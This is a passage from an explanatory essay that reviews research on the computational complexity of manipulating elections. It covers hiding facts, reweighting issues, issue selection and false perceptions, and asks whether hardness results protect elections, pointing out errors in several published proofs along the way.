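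For true facts, the formula printed in the paper has *p* where it should have 1 − *p*, which can lead an adversary to hide the wrong fact. Suppose two true facts have weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and priors of 0.9 and 0.2, so that the correct probability is 0.7. An adversary who can hide one fact and uses the printed formula hides the first, which lowers the belief only to 0.66. Hiding the second would have lowered it to 0.46. The theorem still holds because the gains from hiding each fact are also additive under the corrected formula.

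### What the distance fails to register

The factor 1 − 2*q* shows a problem with how the paper measures deception. It is zero when the correct probability is one half, so every mask scores zero, even one that convinces the observer that one side is 95% sure to win an evenly balanced election.

When the correct probability is below one half, the measure can even count a deception as an improvement. Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 40% of patients, and its advertising leads people to believe that it never does. By this measure, their distance from the truth is 0.40, while that of a patient who knows the correct figure is 0.48. An adversary who used the paper's methods for untargeted attacks would not hide this side effect, because those methods always aim to raise a belief when the correct probability is below one half. Targeted attacks avoid the problem if the target is a certainty,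 such as "no side effects". But if the target is a belief of 40%, the adversary gets the best score by lowering the belief to zero.

The measure also weakens the 1/*n* guarantee. If two of the *n* later events are as uncertain as a coin flip, hiding nothing already scores at least 1. No mask can score more than *n*, so hiding nothing satisfies the guarantee.

The hardness proofs do not have this problem. In the networks behind Theorems 3 and 7, the correct probability of every event is 0, so the distance for each event is the size of the observer's error. Theorem 10 does depend on the measure. With the plain difference between the belief and the correct probability, the effects of hiding a false fact and hiding a true one could cancel out, so the total gain would no longer be the sum of the separate gains. For a single later event, the adversary could still sort the facts twice, once to raise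 the belief and once to lower it, and keep the better mask, but the proof no longer applies when there are several events.

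## Testing whether an election can be turned by changing which issues matter

In the immigration example, the candidate who opposes universal healthcare, environmental regulation and immigration wins once immigration counts for more than half of the total weight. If each issue starts with a third, an adversary has to add just over a sixth to immigration, for instance by taking just over a twelfth from each of the others. In their 2020 election paper, Estornell and colleagues ask how hard it is to find the adversary's best change to the weights when there are many issues, voters and candidates.

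They measure the distance between a voter *v* and a candidate *c* as

d = (Σₖ wₖ |cₖ − vₖ|^p)^(1/p)

where wₖ is the weight of issue *k*. The number *p*, which is at least 1, determines how much one large disagreement counts compared with several small ones. With yes-or-no issues it makes no difference to which candidate is nearest, because every disagreement is 0 or 1.

The model limits the adversary with either a budget for the total change or an interval for each issue. In the example, the changes add up to a third, so a budget of 0.3 would be too small. If the interval for immigration keeps it from counting for more than 45%, the attack fails whatever happens to the other two issues.

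The adversary wants either to get as many votes as possible or to win. These goals can conflict when there are three or more candidates. For example, a candidate with 35 of 100 votes beats rivals with 33 and 32, but a candidate with 40 loses to a rival with 60.

### Why the best weights can be hard to find

A voter prefers the adversary's candidate to a rival, or ranks them equally, if Σₖ wₖaₖ ≥ 0, where aₖ is positive if the adversary's candidate is closer to the voter on issue *k* and negative if the rival is. For the 52 voters who want to restrict immigration, the three values of aₖ are −1, −1 and 1. These conditions are easy to solve together, so an adversary who knew which voters to target could quickly find the weights wₖ. Choosing the voters is difficult because winning some may mean losing others.

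Estornell and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for both goals, even with two candidates, yes-or-no issues and no limit on the adversary. Their proof starts from the issue selection problem, where each issue either counts or doesn't, and adds large blocks of invented voters whose support the adversary needs. These blocks force every issue to have either no weight or the same weight as a reference issue, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing which issues count.

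The printed proof has a loophole because an adversary can put all the weight on the reference issue, which appears in two copies. The original voters agree with the favored candidate on one copy and disagree on the other, and since the model breaks ties in the candidate's favor, the candidate wins all their votes. The loophole closes if these voters disagree on both copies and the proof starts from the version of issue selection in which ties go against the candidate, a version that Lu and colleagues also found to be hard.

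For 100 original voters and 10 issues, the construction needs more than 180,000 invented voters in carefully balanced blocks. No real electorate looks like this, so the result may not apply in practice.

### Few voters or few issues

With few voters, the adversary can check, for every group of voters, whether some permitted weights would win all its members, then use the weights that win the largest group. With interval limits, each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With a budget, it is either a linear program or a slightly more general convex one. Ten voters form 1,024 groups, but 100 voters form more than 10^30, so this method is practical for a committee but not for a national election.

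If there are few issues, many voters hold the same positions, and the adversary can treat them as one voter with many votes. Even in an electorate of millions, three yes-or-no issues allow only eight kinds of voter, which can be combined into 256 groups. Five issues allow 32 kinds and over four billion groups, but in a two-candidate race the adversary doesn't have to check every group. Each kind of voter who can be swayed switches sides at a boundary in the space of possible issue weights. With five issues there are at most 15 boundaries, and they divide the space into fewer than 2,000 regions. All weights within a region give the same result, so the adversary only has to try one set from each, apart from exact ties on the boundaries.

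The number of issues that matter in a real election is an empirical question. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* cites Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House" model as a sign that a few issues usually decide the outcome. The model is weak support for this claim, because its keys include factors like scandals and the state of the economy, on which candidates don't take positions. But if a few issues do usually decide elections, computation is no obstacle to an adversary in a two-candidate race.

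Adjustable weights can also make the adversary's problem easier than all-or-nothing selection. Suppose there is one voter, with two issues and three candidates, and the candidates' positions give these distances from the voter:

| Weights of the two issues | Favored candidate | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

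The first three rows show the only possible selections of issues, and the favored candidate loses in all of them. The candidate wins when the two issues have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With many issues and rivals, finding a winning selection means solving inequalities in which every unknown is 0 or 1. Lu and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete even for a single voter. If the unknowns can be fractions, the same inequalities form a linear program.

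Small details can change the problem's complexity. Lu and colleagues find that with yes-or-no issues and three voters, issue selection is tractable if ties go against the adversary's candidate but NP-hard if ties go in the candidate's favor. The hardness result is a poor reason to think an election is safer in the second case, since ties there help the adversary.

### Voters who are only more likely to switch

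So far, every voter has been certain to vote for the nearest candidate. Estornell and colleagues also consider voters who are only more likely to do so. In the simplest version, that probability changes in proportion to the weighted difference between the candidates.

In the immigration example, the probability that each of the 52 voters who want restrictions votes for the candidate who opposes all three policies could then equal immigration's weight. The other 48 still vote for the rival. At equal weights, the candidate can expect about 17 votes. To expect more than 50, immigration must have over 96% of the weight instead of just over half.

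The best weights are easy to compute in this linear version because each issue brings a fixed number of expected votes per unit of weight. The adversary moves weight from the worst issues to the best until it reaches the limit. But actually turning this election is much harder than turning the one with deterministic voters.

A more realistic response is S-shaped, so that nearly undecided voters react strongly to a change in weights and committed voters hardly react at all. Estornell and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard under this response, even with two candidates. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it allows several weights to equal 1 at once, while the model requires all the weights to add up to 1. The claim is still plausible, because a very steep S-curve is almost the same as deterministic voting.

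The 2020 paper contains no experiments. It also gives all voters the same weights, which it lists as a limitation. A campaign about immigration may affect a border town and a farming region differently, and an adversary who could target each separately would have options the model leaves out.

### A simple method tested, and the effect of diverse opinions

Lu and colleagues tested issue selection in experiments on artificial elections. Their greedy method repeatedly adds the issue that gains the most votes and stops when any further issue would lose votes, much like their method for hiding facts. The elections had 3 candidates, 100 voters and 10 issues by default. They varied one of these numbers at a time and generated 100 elections for each setting.

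When positions could be any number and there were fewer than five candidates, the greedy method achieved at least about 80% of the best possible vote total. It did better as the number of voters grew. Yet Lu and colleagues had proved that, even with two candidates, no polynomial-time method for this problem can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total unless P equals NP.

Yes-or-no issues were easier still, because in elections generated in a similar way, campaigning on the single best issue was nearly always optimal. The researchers had to design a special distribution to get a meaningful test. On elections drawn from it, the simple methods quickly got worse as the number of candidates increased. As with the factor-of-2 guarantee, achieving a good share of the best total may not be enough to win.

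Wu and colleagues studied false beliefs about a candidate's positions and concluded that the difficulty of the adversary's problem depends on how diverse voters' opinions are. If all voters belong to a few groups, of any size, and the members of each group share the same views, many issues become interchangeable. With three groups and yes-or-no issues, there are only eight patterns of agreement, so the adversary only has to choose how many issues of each pattern to lie about. For 60 issues, this leaves at most about 27 million combinations, compared with more than a billion billion sets of individual issues.

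Wu and colleagues infer from this that elections with diverse voters are highly resistant to manipulation and that polarization makes them easy to manipulate, but their theorems support narrower claims. In a polarized electorate, the adversary can quickly find out *whether* an attack exists, and the answer may be no. If 60% of voters agree with the rival on everything and the adversary can lie about only one issue in ten, a fast algorithm will report that the adversary's candidate loses. For diverse electorates, the theorems show that some cases are hard, but not that most are.

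### Does computational hardness protect elections?

Research on election manipulation predates Vorobeychik's work. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more candidates, voters can sometimes benefit from voting insincerely under every reasonable voting rule. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that computational complexity could still protect elections. They found a voting rule under which the winner is easy to determine, but working out how to profit from an insincere vote is NP-complete. In 1992 they extended the approach to adding and deleting candidates or voters, which, according to Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, started the study of election control.

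The argument is that attackers must work out what to do before they can do it. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) adds that in some settings the attackers are software agents with limited computing power and no human intuition. It also defends worst-case results as a necessary first step, since asking how often a problem is hard is pointless if it is always easy.

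Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, explain the main objection using the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-complete, but it is easy when the numbers are small, and a nearly equal division is always easy to find. They describe similar results for insincere voting. Under the Borda count, in which voters award points by rank, one fast method sometimes misses a plan that would work for a group of manipulators, but in those cases it would succeed if the group had one more member.

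Other researchers had shown that if all rankings of the candidates are equally likely, even a random insincere vote succeeds often enough to be worrying under almost any reasonable rule. Real votes are not random, and Faliszewski and Procaccia considered the question unsettled. Experimental work has mostly strengthened the objection. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, studied when hard cases occur and became more doubtful that complexity is any barrier. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), several experimental studies have found that many computationally hard election problems can often be solved efficiently in practical cases.

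The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*. They asked whether an attacker could settle for a nearly optimal plan, such as one that adds a few more candidates than necessary. For most of the NP-hard standard control problems they examined, no fast method can guarantee a plan within any reasonable factor of the best. Some of these problems involve splitting the voters or candidates into two groups, and even telling whether any split works is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to tell whether an adversary can win by choosing issue weights, but all of these results concern only the worst case.

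An earlier paper, *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2018), tests this more directly. It models an attacker who gives a message to a limited number of people in a social network, who may then pass it on. Everyone the message influences moves the target candidate up or down one place in their ranking. The researchers used four real networks of 1,224 to 2,888 members and assigned the voters' preferences at random.

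A fast method for changing the expected margin of victory achieved, on average, at least 73% of the best possible change in every setting, and nearly 100% with two candidates. Wilder and Vorobeychik concluded that "computational hardness may not always be a practical barrier".

Maximizing the probability of winning was harder. The fast method achieved only 40% to 60% of the best result on average, and in some narrow races it found a plan with a 0.1% chance of success where one with a 99% chance existed. An attacker could still find the better plan on a network of this size as the researchers did, by using an exact method based on integer programming. That method might be too slow on a network of millions, where the fast one would still work.

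Vorobeychik later gave a talk called "Is it (computationally) hard to steal an election?" Its abstract, on WashU's page *TRIADS Speaker Series with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, covers issue selection, issue weights and false perceptions, and describes all three problems as NP-hard in general. For weights and perceptions, it describes diversity of opinion as crucial, because control is hard if views are highly diverse but tractable if voters form a few like-minded groups. He also planned to discuss mitigations, so he evidently did not think computational hardness was enough protection.

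*Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2019) models a defender who tries to limit the effect of a false story that an attacker spreads through advertising channels. In the experiments, fast approximation methods gave the defender nearly optimal strategies.

Overall, the case against relying on hardness is stronger. The hardness proofs depend on carefully constructed elections, while simple methods did well on most of the artificial elections that researchers generated. None of Vorobeychik's experiments used real voters' positions, so it remains uncertain how these methods would perform on such data.

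### Can anyone shift the weights?

An adversary who has computed the best weights still has to get voters to adopt them, which political scientists call priming. Estornell and colleagues give Brexit as an example, since EU membership was a comparatively minor issue for British voters until 2016. *Voter Priming Campaigns* (Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Matthews that found clear evidence of issue priming across six US national elections.

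Such evidence is hard to interpret because campaigns also choose issues that voters already care about. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White avoided this problem in an experiment published in *Science* in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed policy topics in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the articles led to extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume.

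That is about 9% of a normal week's discussion. Even on the generous assumption that issue weights follow discussion exactly, a 9% increase in the immigration example would raise immigration's weight only from 33% to about 35%, far short of the half that the adversary needs. The same increase would be enough if immigration already had 49% of the weight, and a longer campaign by larger outlets could do more.

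More discussion of an issue also doesn't prove that people give it more weight when they vote. In 2009, Gabriel Lenz reexamined several apparent cases of priming and found that many people had instead learned where their preferred party or politician stood and adopted that position. In the spatial model, this changes voters' positions but not the weights they give to issues.

Rivals can also respond. In Shaki and colleagues' model, every candidate spends money to make issues more prominent, and an issue's weight is its share of the total prominence. Suppose the three issues in the immigration example start with a prominence of one third each, and one side adds 1 to immigration. Its weight rises to two thirds, and the candidate who opposes all three policies wins if voters are deterministic. If the other side then adds 1 to healthcare, immigration's weight falls to 44% and the attack fails.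 Vorobeychik's models of issue selection and issue weights include only one adversary and no response from a rival, so an adversary facing an opponent with similar resources would achieve less than these models predict.
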